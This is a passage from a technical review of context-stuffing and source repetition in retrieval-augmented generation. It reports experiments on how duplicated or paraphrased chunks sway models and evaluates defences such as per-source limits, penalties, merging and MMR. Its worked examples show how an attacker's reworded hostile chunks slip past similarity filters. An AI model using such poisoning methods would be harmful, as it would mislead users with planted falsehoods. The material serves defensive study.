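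| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Only Qwen3-4B gave the claim a clearly higher probability when one study was repeated, and the rise was almost as large as with five separate studies. Qwen3-1.7B's probability hardly changed in either case. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini gave the claim a lower probability when one study was repeated and a higher one when there were five separate studies.

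For three of the four models, repeating the supporting study helped the claim more when the prompt also contained an opposing study. Repetition then raised the probability by about 5 points for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, though neither model's verdict changed. Qwen3-1.7B, which repetition had not affected before, chose "support" 69 percentage points more often. Repetition had affected Qwen3-4B when there was no opposing study, but it had little effect when there was one.

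### Apparent agreement between several sources

Copies of a text can also appear under several sources' names, as when many newspapers print the same agency story. Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat such copies as confirmation. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. No report contradicted the claims.

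| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Ten copies, ten outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of false claims each model accepted. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. They had no way to tell true claims from false ones, so the experiment measures how persuasive the reports were, not how well the models detect lies.

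Three copies of a report from one outlet nearly tripled the share of claims that phi4 accepted, but made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so its acceptance rate could not rise much. When the same three copies came from three outlets, Llama 3.2 went from accepting almost none of the claims to accepting most of them, which shows that it was affected by the number of outlet names and not by repetition alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

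Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in their experiment it did favour a claim that one source had repeated. They had the model choose between two conflicting claims, whereas Wang and colleagues had it judge a single claim that nothing contradicted. Repetition by one source may be enough to decide a close choice but not to make the model accept a doubtful claim presented alone. This would fit most of what Wang and colleagues found, but phi4 is an exception, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

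Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies of a report than after three, though Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because it accepted 93% of claims when the researchers placed three copies among seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but excluding those only raises its acceptance rate for ten copies from 50% to 61%. Prompt length may partly explain the drop for Llama 3.2, which accepted only 40% in the test with unrelated reports. An attacker who fills every slot with identical text could therefore do worse against some models than one who fills only a few.

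Varying the wording had opposite effects on two of the models. When three outlets reported a claim in different words instead of identical text, Llama 3.2's acceptance of the claim fell from 71% to 34%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 76% to 100%. Different wording suggests independent reporting, but a language model can easily rewrite one story three times.

These results don't depend on forcing a yes-or-no answer. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies from different outlets. The models were harder to mislead when they had prior knowledge. For lies that contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Stuffing is therefore probably most effective on subjects the model knows little about, such as a company's internal documents or recent news, which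 are also the subjects for which people most need retrieval.

Metales and colleagues then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. With three copies, Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of the claims, phi4 82% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none, compared with 64% from a single report without a note. It also rejected all the true claims. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, when the note should only have made the three reports count as one. Labelling copies in the prompt is thus an unreliable way to correct for them. The same researchers had more success showing the model only one report per group of copies.

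### Repetition without source labels

Many RAG prompts give the model only the text of each chunk, without showing which chunks share a source. Naphade studied this situation with 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web passages. Naphade first recorded a model's answer without any documents, then added up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one.

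| Model | Answer changed, distinct | Answer changed, paraphrased | Documents needed, distinct | Documents needed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed the answer to more of the questions, but distinct documents changed answers with fewer texts. The difference in the number of texts is less reliable because the averages include only questions where the answer changed. The additional answers that paraphrases changed may include harder ones that needed more documents, which would raise the average for paraphrases. However, Llama-3.1-70B's results at each number of documents show the same pattern. Distinct documents did better when there were one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as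 the number grew.

If that pattern holds elsewhere, a limit of one or two chunks per source would keep a source from repeating itself enough to become more persuasive than independent evidence, though Naphade did not test such a limit.

Further documents of either kind also changed fewer answers when the prompt began with one document on each side. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases lost more of their effect than distinct documents did, though in some smaller models paraphrases remained stronger in certain cases. Keeping even one rival chunk in the prompt could therefore reduce the harm from repetition as well as from crowding out. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Wang and colleagues, where an opposing study made most models more sensitive to repetition. But the models in Naphade's test already leaned towards an answer, so the added documents always had to overcome that leaning.

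The experiment by Ross and colleagues involved no disagreement, because the models knew nothing about the fictional events and every document supported the same answer. Extra copies and paraphrases made almost no difference. Repeating a fact did not help the models find or understand it, so including an honest source five times does little to improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the number of records matters when the words stay the same. They presented 160 words from one document to four models, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 points. Merging 160 words from four sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

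In these tests, a source's share of the evidence words stayed nearly constant while its share of the records changed. The result suggests that the number of records matters apart from the number of words, and that cutting a report into smaller chunks can give it more weight. But using four records also added headers and 43 to 63 tokens. In a stricter comparison, every prompt had six records, the same headers and the same total length, and only the number of records containing the 160 words changed. The effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 were in the expected direction, but four had confidence intervals that included zero. Much of the original effect therefore came from the extra text around the evidence.

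Liu and colleagues repeated the stricter comparison with 48 pairs of invented products, and the direction of the effect depended on the model. Splitting one marketing message into four records helped it by 10 to 27 points in three models but hurt it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Merging four independent reports weakened them in three models but slightly strengthened them in Qwen3-8B.

Full copies had a more consistent effect. Across six models, four copies of one text moved the probabilities by 9 to 52 points towards the answer that text supported. When the researchers had three of these models write out answers, copying shifted those answers by 16 to 21 points. The written answers are a useful check because most of the other figures come from probabilities, which don't always match what a model writes.

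### Position

There is good evidence that the order of the chunks affects answers. In Naphade's experiments, models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came before the opposing one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%. Naphade also cites earlier research in which models made the least use of information in the middle of a long prompt, which would favour the last chunks as well as the first.

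Order can have a much larger effect than that. In the product test by Liu and colleagues, keeping four independent reports separate instead of merging them raised Qwen3-8B's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. Averaging the two gives a fall of about 4 points, which hides both effects. Researchers who test only one order could mistake an effect of position for an effect of repetition, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair of tables in both orders.

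It is less clear that a larger share leads to a better position. If the chunks are in random order, a source with s of the K slots has a chance of s / K of being first. Its chance of holding both the first and the last slot is

s(s − 1) / (K(K − 1))

When K = 5 and the order is random, a source with four slots comes first 80% of the time and fills both the first and last slots 60% of the time. With two slots, these chances fall to 40% and 10%, so a smaller share reduces the source's advantage.

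Many systems order chunks by score, so the best match comes first no matter how many other chunks its source has. A source limit normally keeps each source's highest-scoring chunks. A source that held the first four of five places would still hold the first, and probably the second, under a limit of two. A source limit therefore does less to block position than the other two routes. Naphade suggests putting the documents in random order, which prevents any source from reliably getting the best place but doesn't stop the model from favouring whichever chunk comes first.

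### Results on newer models

Neither of the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025), was consistently safer than the older ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored three copies from one outlet but accepted every false claim that appeared in three different wordings. GPT-5-mini distinguished repeated evidence from independent evidence when it was given all the evidence, but it lost the most accuracy when it had to search for the evidence itself.

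*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested search agents built on 13 models against manipulated web content in more than 6,000 cases and found that their vulnerability varied. One attack replaces the top three search results, which both removes competing evidence and fills the early positions. Because the effects differ so much between models, and sometimes reverse, an operator can't assume that a result from one model applies to another. Crowding out is more predictable because the retriever, not the model that reads the chunks, determines which ones reach the prompt.

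## Limiting the number of chunks per source

A program can prevent crowding out when it selects chunks, before the model reads anything. It fetches more candidates than it needs, labels each with its source, and uses a rule based on those labels to pick the K chunks it passes to the model. The embeddings and the model stay the same.

An operator could instead leave every chunk in the prompt and tell the model which ones share a source. Liu and colleagues tested this on 47 factual questions. Each prompt held two records from separate original sources that supported the right answer and one from a third source that supported a wrong answer. When the wrong record appeared eight times instead of once, accuracy fell by 27 points for Phi-4-mini, 4 for Qwen3-4B and 1 for Qwen3-8B. Labeling each record with its original source and telling the model to count records from the same source once barely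 changed the Qwen models' accuracy and lowered Phi-4-mini's by another 7 points. Deleting the seven extra copies beforehand is certain to reverse the losses from repetition, because it restores the original prompt. But the experiment used the true original sources, which a working system would first have to find.

### Attaching source labels

The label normally comes from metadata that the indexing program stored with each chunk, such as a file identifier or domain name. Some chunks will have no label, and the program needs a rule for them. If it treats each one as a separate source, anyone who can leave out the label can avoid the limit. If it groups them all under a single "unknown" source, the limit still holds, but some independent texts will be counted as one source. Zvec's *One Query, Diverse Results* (2026) describes a grouped search, in an open-source vector database, that omits documents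 whose grouping field is empty. An operator who doesn't know this could fail to notice that part of the collection is missing from the results.

A chunk can also have two labels, for instance when an article has two authors. The safest approach is probably to count it toward both authors' limits. The same method works for limits at several levels. A program could allow two chunks per document and three per site by counting the chunks from each document and each site, and skipping any chunk that would exceed either limit.

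### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is a fixed limit of c chunks per source:

1. Sort the N candidates by score and set every source's count to zero.
2. Take the next chunk on the list. If its source has fewer than c chosen chunks, choose it and add one to the count. Otherwise skip it.
3. Stop after choosing K chunks or reaching the end of the list.

No set of K chunks that obeys the limit has a higher total score than the set the program selects, because the program skips a chunk only when it has already selected c chunks from the same source that score at least as high.

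Another rule takes sources in turn. The program ranks the sources by their best chunk, takes the best chunk from each, then the second-best from each, and so on until it has K chunks. This spreads the slots as widely as possible without anyone having to choose c. But it can give a slot to a source that barely matches the question ahead of a strong second chunk from a better source.

Alibaba Cloud documents a version of this for its search service, with one setting for how many documents to take from each source per round and another for the number of rounds. In its example, source *a* has three documents, *b* has one and *c* has two. Taking up to two per source in one round gives *a, a, b, c, c*, while taking one per source in each of two rounds gives *a, b, c, a, c*. Both lists contain the same five documents, but if only the first three go into the prompt, the first list covers two sources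 and the second covers three.

The third rule is a penalty. Each time the program chooses a chunk, it multiplies the scores of the remaining chunks from that source by a number g between 0 and 1. If m chunks from a source are already in, its next chunk competes with

adjusted score = score × gᵐ

With g = 1, chunks are ranked by score alone. With g = 0, each source gets one chunk until the sources run out. For values in between, a source can fill more slots, but each extra chunk must outscore competing chunks by a wider margin. Maximal marginal relevance, a better-known method, lowers a chunk's score for resembling the text already chosen, whereas this penalty depends only on the source label.

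### A worked example

Suppose K = 5 and the search returns ten candidates from five sources, A to E:

A1 .92, A2 .91, A3 .90, A4 .89, B1 .88, A5 .87, C1 .85, B2 .83, D1 .80, E1 .70

Plain ranking takes the first five chunks, four of which come from source A. With a limit of two chunks per source, the program takes A1 and A2, skips A3 and A4, takes B1, skips A5, and fills the last two slots with C1 and B2.

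The penalty takes more arithmetic. With g = 0.9, the leading candidates at each step are as follows.

| Step | Three highest adjusted scores | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 .920, A2 .910, A3 .900 | A1 |
| 2 | B1 .880, C1 .850, B2 .830 | B1 |
| 3 | C1 .850, A2 .819, A3 .810 | C1 |
| 4 | A2 .819, A3 .810, A4 .801 | A2 |
| 5 | D1 .800, B2 .747, A3 .729 | D1 |

The next table compares the results. The mean score uses the original scores, not the adjusted ones.

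| Rule | Chunks chosen | A's share | Effective number of sources | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | A1 A2 A3 A4 B1 | 0.8 | 1.47 | .900 |
| c = 3 | A1 A2 A3 B1 C1 | 0.6 | 2.27 | .892 |
| c = 2 | A1 A2 B1 C1 B2 | 0.4 | 2.78 | .878 |
| g = 0.9 | A1 B1 C1 A2 D1 | 0.4 | 3.57 | .872 |
| c = 1, or one chunk per turn | A1 B1 C1 D1 E1 | 0.2 | 5 | .830 |

A limit of two nearly doubles the effective number of sources and lowers the mean score by .022. Going from two to one lowers the mean further, by more than twice as much, mostly because it brings in E1, a much weaker match. The penalty selects the same chunks as c = 2, except that D1 replaces B2. That swap lowers the mean by only .006 and adds a fourth source. The penalty also keeps E1 out, and would do so for any g above about 0.77 (.70 / .91), because A2 would still outscore E1. With a fixed limit, an operator could get a similar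 result by setting a minimum score.

The answer may be worse even if the mean score falls only slightly, because the score measures only how well a chunk matches the question.

A weakness of the penalty, compared with a fixed limit, is that its strength depends on how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example of the manual with chunks between 0.78 and 0.82, a g of 0.9 puts all three independent reports ahead of the manual's second chunk, so the penalty acts much like a limit of one. But it can be too weak against planted text that matches the question unusually well. Pathak and Sharma's added documents scored about 0.98, while the lowest-scoring ordinary chunk in the top ten scored about 0.68. If the ordinary chunks all come from different sources and the planted ones share a label, the fourth planted chunk still has an adjusted score of 0.98 × 0.9³ = 0.714 and the fifth has 0.643,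 so one source could take up to four of the ten slots. An operator who wants a guaranteed maximum can add a fixed limit to the penalty.

The formula's other weakness is that it assumes positive scores. *MacRAG* (Lim, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that some re-rankers produce negative ones. Multiplying −2 by 0.9 gives −1.8, so the penalty raises the score instead of lowering it. A program has to convert these re-rankers' scores to a positive scale before applying the penalty.

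### Merging instead of dropping

All three rules discard chunks, and a discarded chunk may contain something the others don't. Liu and colleagues propose merging chunks instead. Their method groups the retrieved records by source, deletes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages, and gives the model one record per source, up to a fixed size.

They describe the result as a sum with one term per source. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets of distinct passages from each source, then

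evidence = a(A₁) + a(A₂) + … + a(Aₙ), where no term is larger than B

Here a is any procedure that turns a set of passages into a single record. A set contains each passage only once, so another copy changes nothing. A new passage from the same source can change that source's term, but it can't add a term or push the existing one above B. This bounds what goes into the prompt, but not how strongly the model responds to it.

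In their experiments, a merged record of 160 words from one document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 3 to 30 points more than a 40-word record from the same document. Merging a source's chunks therefore gives it more influence than limiting it to one chunk. When they split the same text into four separate records, the source generally had more influence than when the text was merged.

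Merging also takes up more space. If every chunk in the worked example has 400 tokens and each source may use up to 800, the prompt holds A1 and A2 as one record, B1 and B2 as another, and single chunks from C, D and E. These seven chunks fill five slots and use 2,800 tokens, compared with 2,000 under any of the other rules. Measured by tokens, the effective number of sources is 4.45. If the prompt had room for only 2,000 tokens, an equal split would give each source 400, and merging would give the same result as c = 1.

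Lim and colleagues use a related method to improve answers to questions that need facts from several documents. Their system picks a set number of distinct documents, then joins each chosen chunk to its neighbours in the document to make one longer passage. It ranks documents by combining the scores of their chunks, for which Lim and colleagues suggest the mean, the maximum or the sum, among other options. Summing the scores favours documents with many matching chunks, which brings back the advantage of length that a source limit is supposed to remove. Taking the maximum favours long documents much less, though they still have more chances to contain one high-scoring chunk.

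### Limiting tokens

A limit on chunks does little if chunks vary in size. In the earlier example of one 4,000-token chunk and four 250-token chunks, even c = 1 would leave the long source with 80% of the text.

To limit tokens, the program keeps a running total for each source and accepts a chunk only if the total stays within T. If a chunk would push the total over T, the program can skip it or shorten it. Skipping the chunk may leave the source out entirely, and shortening it may remove the sentence with the answer. Splitting documents into smaller chunks during indexing avoids having to choose between the two.

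A fixed T does not fix the source's share, because the share also depends on how much text the other sources supply. If R is the number of tokens from all the other sources and s is the largest share one source may have, its text must be no longer than

T = s × R / (1 − s)

In the example, R is 1,000, so T would have to be 667 tokens to hold the long source to 40% of the text. If an operator planned for a 5,000-token prompt and set T to 40% of that, or 2,000 tokens, the source would still fill two-thirds of the text.

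### How many candidates to fetch

The rules can't add chunks that the search didn't return. In the worked example, filling five slots takes eight candidates with c = 2, nine with g = 0.9 and all ten with c = 1. If the program had fetched only five candidates, c = 2 would have left three chunks: A1, A2 and B1.

Suppose one source has m chunks that all outrank everything else, where m is at least c. To fill K slots, the program then needs at least

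N = m + K − c

candidates, and more if other sources also reach the limit. For a 100-chunk report with K = 5 and c = 2, that is 103.

Common settings are much lower. Lim and colleagues consider two to four times as many chunks as they keep, or 14 to 28 for their usual seven. In an example on the Vespa search engine's blog, Bergum fetches 100 candidates to return at most 20. These numbers may be enough for ordinary questions, but a long document or a determined attacker can fill such a pool. A source limit would then keep the attacker's best c chunks, with no chunks from other sources to add.

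Zvec's developers argue that no fixed multiplier is reliable, because even the first 500 results can come from one source. Their database first runs a normal search for the number of chunks it needs and sorts them into groups. If there are too few groups, it continues from where it stopped. The index is a graph that links each vector to its near neighbours, so the search follows the links outward from the best results until it finds enough groups or reaches a scan limit. This adds almost no work when the data is balanced. When the data is skewed, the scan limit caps the extra work, but the database may return fewer groups than the developer asked for.

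A similar approach should work with any database that can filter by metadata. The program runs a search, notes which sources have reached their limit, and searches again with those sources excluded. It repeats this until the slots are full or nothing relevant is left.

Many systems also have a re-ranker, and the limit can go before or after it. A limit before the re-ranker takes little compute, but the first, cruder score then determines which of a source's chunks get re-ranked. Vespa's *Result Diversity* describes both arrangements and says that grouping after the second ranking gives better relevance but takes more compute. But if one source has already filled the pool, a limit after the re-ranker can't bring in chunks from other sources. A loose limit before re-ranking and a tight one after it would address both problems, for example ten chunks per source in a pool of 100 and then two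 in the top five.

### When the sources run out

Sometimes too few sources match to fill K slots, however deep the search goes. If only A and B had matched in the worked example, a limit of two would give A1, A2, B1 and B2, leaving one slot empty.

The program can leave the slot empty or fill it with the best chunk it skipped, which is A3. Filling it gives the model more text on the subject but raises A's share from 50% to 60%. If A were the only match, filling would put all five of its chunks back, and the limit would have no effect. By default, Alibaba Cloud's service moves documents over the limit to the back of the list, so an application that reads the first K results would still include them when sources were scarce. The service discards them only if the developer turns that setting off.

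Filling leftover slots with more chunks from sources that have reached the limit helps an attacker most on subjects that few honest sources cover. Leaving the slots empty is therefore the safer default for a collection that outsiders can add to. Filling them makes more sense in a closed collection of company manuals, because the sources are trusted and the excluded chunks may hold the next steps of a procedure. Alibaba Cloud also lets developers exempt chosen documents from the limit, which would suit a collection that mixes official manuals with public comments.

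### Limits in web search

Web search engines had this problem long before RAG existed. Cutts (2011), then an engineer at Google, writes in *Google 2000 vs. Google 2011* that search engines often returned 50 results from the same domain in 1999 and early 2000. According to Cutts, Google introduced "host crowding" in February 2000, which limited results to two per hostname (the part of a web address that names the server, such as news.example.com).

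Site owners got around Google's limit of two results per hostname within months by creating more subdomains. Cutts had saved the results of over 40,000 searches from October 2000, and in one of them, for "buy domain name", seven of the top ten results came from one domain. They were spread over four hostnames with no more than two results each, so they were within the limit. Google later added code to catch this.

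By late 2007, users were still complaining that some unusual searches returned a page of results from one domain. In *Subdomains and subdirectories*, Cutts said Google had made this less likely but would still show several results from a very relevant domain, such as ibm.com for the search "ibm". Search Engine Roundtable's *Clarification on Sub Domains in Google* (2007) included a forum member's account of a conversation with Cutts. According to that account, a growing "damping factor" would make it harder for a third result from the same domain to rank, and harder still for a fourth. Search Engine Land's *How Changes To The Way Google Handles Subdomains Impact SEO* likewise described a higher bar for relevance rather than a strict cap. This resembles the penalty g, although Google never published a formula.

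The 2019 change returned to a plain limit of two results per site. According to the announcement quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google could still show more when they were especially relevant, and it could treat subdomains as separate sites when that made sense. Google's current guide to its ranking systems still describes the limit and both exceptions.

The effect was small. The search-marketing company Moz compared results for 10,000 keywords and found that average site diversity rose from 90.23% to 90.72% (Search Engine Roundtable, *Moz*, 2019). Most result pages were already varied, so the rule had little to change. A RAG system that has never had a limit and stores a long document as a hundred separate chunks has more room to improve.

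The exception for relevance also has a drawback. A commenter on Cutts's 2011 post objected that people who search for a company's name may be researching it, and that extra results from the company's own site push criticism off the page. The exception allows this crowding out because the site matches the search so well. This matters more in RAG, because stuffing attacks are also designed to get high scores, and because the model has only the chunks the program gives it, while a person using a search engine can turn to the second page.

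### Support in current software

Many search engines and vector databases offer grouping, which returns a set number of results for each value of a field. The options described here are all off unless a developer requests them, so an ordinary query doesn't limit the number of chunks per source. The table gives the defaults once grouping is on.

| Software | Chunks per source by default | Other behaviour |
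|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | Up to 3 | Returns up to 10 groups |
| Zilliz Cloud | 1 | The result limit counts groups, not chunks |
| Alibaba DashVector | Up to 10 | Returns up to 10 groups |
| Alibaba Cloud's distinct clause | 1 | Keeps the remaining documents at the back of the list |
| Elasticsearch | 1 | Can return more per group, with extra queries |
| OpenSearch | 1 | Works with combined keyword and vector queries since version 3.1 |

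The figures come from Qdrant's *Query point groups*, Zilliz's *Grouping Search*, Alibaba Cloud's *Group Retrieval Documentation*, Alibaba Cloud's page on the distinct clause, Elastic's *Collapse search results* and OpenSearch's *Collapsing hybrid query results*. Zilliz Cloud is a managed version of the open-source database Milvus.

The defaults can mislead a developer who expects K chunks. Qdrant's settings allow up to 30 chunks, and Zilliz gives an example in which a limit of 20 returns up to 60. DashVector allows ten chunks per group, so one source could still supply every chunk if the application then kept only the top ten.

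To get a fixed limit from a grouped search, a program can request K groups of c chunks, join them into one list, sort it by score and keep the first K. K groups are enough because each contains a chunk that scores higher than any chunk from the sources left out. Chroma (2026) added grouping to its cloud service in January 2026, and its documentation illustrates the same sequence with an example that keeps the best three results per category and returns 30 in total. The database turbopuffer can more directly limit how many results share the same value for one or more fields.

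Grouping inside the database also avoids returning too few results. Qdrant's *Grouping* describes a search whose ten results all come from three documents. Removing the duplicates afterwards leaves three results, whereas requesting ten groups returns ten documents in one search.

Vespa offers a different control, which sets the minimum number of distinct values the results should include, if that many are available. It doesn't limit how much each source contributes. To do that, a developer can use Vespa's collapsefield setting, which keeps only the highest-ranked result for each value, or its grouping feature, which also allows limits above one. OpenAI's file search has no per-file cap in its ranking options, so a developer would have to fetch extra results and apply the limit in the application.

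All these tools group chunks by a stored value, such as a file identifier or a domain. An operator who wants to limit the number of chunks per owner or per original report has to first identify the owner or report behind each chunk and store that information with the chunk.

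## Re-ranking for dissimilar content

Some re-rankers select for dissimilar content, which requires only the text of the chunks and not the source labels that a source limit needs. They compare the candidates with one another and favor those that differ from the chunks already selected. This often brings more sources into the prompt, but only as a side effect, because the re-ranking doesn't take into account where a chunk came from.

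### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known method of this kind is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. MMR chooses one chunk at a time. At each step it takes the unchosen chunk d with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × (greatest sim(d, s) for any chunk s already chosen)

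Here q is the question and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. With λ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary ranking by relevance. As λ falls towards 0, difference from the chosen chunks counts for more. Nothing has been chosen at the first step, so the most relevant chunk always goes in. After that, the penalty depends only on the chosen chunk most similar to the candidate, so a candidate that copies one chosen chunk is penalised as much as one that copies them all.

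Carbonell and Goldstein designed MMR for people browsing search results and for summarising documents. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over the standard ranking for a search task. Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting with a λ of about 0.3 to survey a subject, then searching again with about 0.7 to focus on the important parts. They also advised a high λ for anyone who wants documents that reinforce each other. In RAG, a model needs such documents when weighing a disputed claim, and a low λ removes them.

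LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building RAG systems, both include MMR. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers can turn it on with a single switch, but that neither framework includes guidance on when to do so.

### Determinants and aspects

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of chunks at once. Each chunk can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction is its meaning. The weight of a set is the square of the volume that its arrows span, which a program calculates as a determinant. For two chunks with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s, this is

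weight = r₁² × r₂² × (1 − s²)

The last factor is 0.04 when the similarity is 0.98 and 0.64 when it is 0.60, so a pair of near-copies scores much lower. The same principle applies to larger sets, where the calculation uses every pairwise similarity, whereas MMR uses only the closest match.

MMR and DPPs measure how different the texts are, but texts can differ without covering what the question asks. Brouillette and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document. One question needed two Wikipedia articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" (a list of British awards) and "George V" (the king at the time). Plain search returned the 1925 list and four lists from other years. MMR with λ = 0.5 kept the 1925 list and replaced the others with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a marquess. The five articles were varied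 but still didn't include "George V".

Aspect-based methods instead divide the question into parts, such as whether a drug works and whether it is safe, and give a chunk less credit for covering a part that the chosen chunks already cover. Brouillette and colleagues cite web-search research by Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, who found that promoting documents merely for being dissimilar did not reliably improve on an ordinary ranking.

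Covering more aspects of a question doesn't guarantee more sources. A manufacturer's brochure can cover both whether a drug works and whether it is safe. If a re-ranker picks the brochure's chunks first and counts each aspect as covered after one chunk, it will treat an independent trial as repetition, even if the trial contradicts the brochure.

### Different text from the same source

Content diversity and source diversity often go together, but each can occur without the other. Two chapters of one report can differ completely in content, and two laboratories that independently measure the same quantity may write nearly identical sentences. A method that compares text will keep both chapters and drop the text from one of the laboratories.

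Suppose an attacker tries to stuff the context of a system that has four slots and uses MMR with λ = 0.5. The attacker's three hostile chunks, H1, H2 and H3, have relevance scores of .92, .91 and .90. Three honest chunks from separate sources, B, C and D, score .88, .85 and .80. The honest chunks agree, so the similarity between any two of them is .90. The similarity between any hostile chunk and any honest one is .55.

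If the hostile chunks are near-copies, with a similarity of .98, the MMR values are as follows.

| Step | H1 | H2 | H3 | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .460 | .455 | .450 | .440 | .425 | .400 | H1 |
| 2 | – | −.035 | −.040 | .165 | .150 | .125 | B |
| 3 | – | −.035 | −.040 | – | −.025 | −.050 | C |
| 4 | – | −.035 | −.040 | – | – | −.050 | H2 |

At step 2, H2's value is 0.5 × .91 − 0.5 × .98 = −.035, while B's is 0.5 × .88 − 0.5 × .55 = .165. The penalty for similarity to H1 keeps H2 out until the last step, so the attacker gets two slots instead of the three they would get from plain ranking.

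Now suppose the attacker rewords the chunks so that they resemble each other at only .60.

| Step | H1 | H2 | H3 | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .460 | .455 | .450 | .440 | .425 | .400 | H1 |
| 2 | – | .155 | .150 | .165 | .150 | .125 | B |
| 3 | – | .155 | .150 | – | −.025 | −.050 | H2 |
| 4 | – | – | .150 | – | −.025 | −.050 | H3 |

The attacker now gets three slots, and C drops out because it resembles B. Plain ranking would choose the same four chunks, so MMR has only changed their order. Adjusting λ can't fix this, because H2 and H3 are more relevant than C and less similar to the chosen chunks.

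Losing C matters because C independently supports B, which the hostile chunks contradict. Without C, the prompt contains three statements of the false claim and one of the true one. If no one disputed the facts, losing C would hardly matter, because its content is much the same as B's.

Even in the case with near-copies, MMR would still rank an exact copy of H1 ahead of D at the last step, with values of −.040 and −.050. *Better RAG using Relevant Information Gain* (2024) likewise lists as a limitation that MMR can favour exact duplicates because they keep a high relevance score. A higher λ makes this worse, and above about 0.62 the near-copies take three slots too.

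A DPP handles the near-copies better. When the arrow lengths are the relevance scores, the set with the greatest weight is H1, B, C and D, so the attacker gets one slot. But when the hostile chunks are reworded, the set with the greatest weight is H1, H2, H3 and B, so the attacker again gets three.

### How much rewording it takes

The figure of .60 is an assumption, but with λ = 0.5 the attacker gets three slots whenever the hostile chunks' similarity to each other is below .95. Metales and colleagues measured machine rewrites and found a median similarity to the originals of .89 to .98, depending on the similarity model, so the median is below .95 under some models and above it under others.

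In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared near-copied and reworded hostile passages. For each of 500 questions, they used a group of six passages that all supported the same wrong answer. A filter for shared words caught every group of near-copies and none of the reworded groups. Embedding-based filters also caught all the near-copies, but their results on reworded groups depended on the threshold.

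| Similarity threshold | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on one topic wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| .90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| .95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| .99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These numbers are more favourable to MMR than the worked example. In this embedding model, the chunks in most reworded groups were still more alike than most honest pairs, so MMR would probably penalise them more heavily than the honest chunks. But similarity values from different embedding models aren't comparable, and the attacker was trying to avoid shared words rather than shared meaning.

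Lee and Kim also measured the effect on answers. They gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question. Six were hostile, two supported the right answer and two were filler.

| Answer | Near-copies | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other wrong answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The reworded passages produced the attacker's answer almost six times as often as the near-copies. The near-copies did other damage, mostly by leading the model to refuse or give an unrelated answer. A method that removes copies but keeps rewordings therefore removes the less dangerous kind of passage if the goal is to stop a particular false answer. Lee and Kim fixed which passages the model read, so their experiment doesn't show what MMR would have selected.

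### A test of MMR under poisoning

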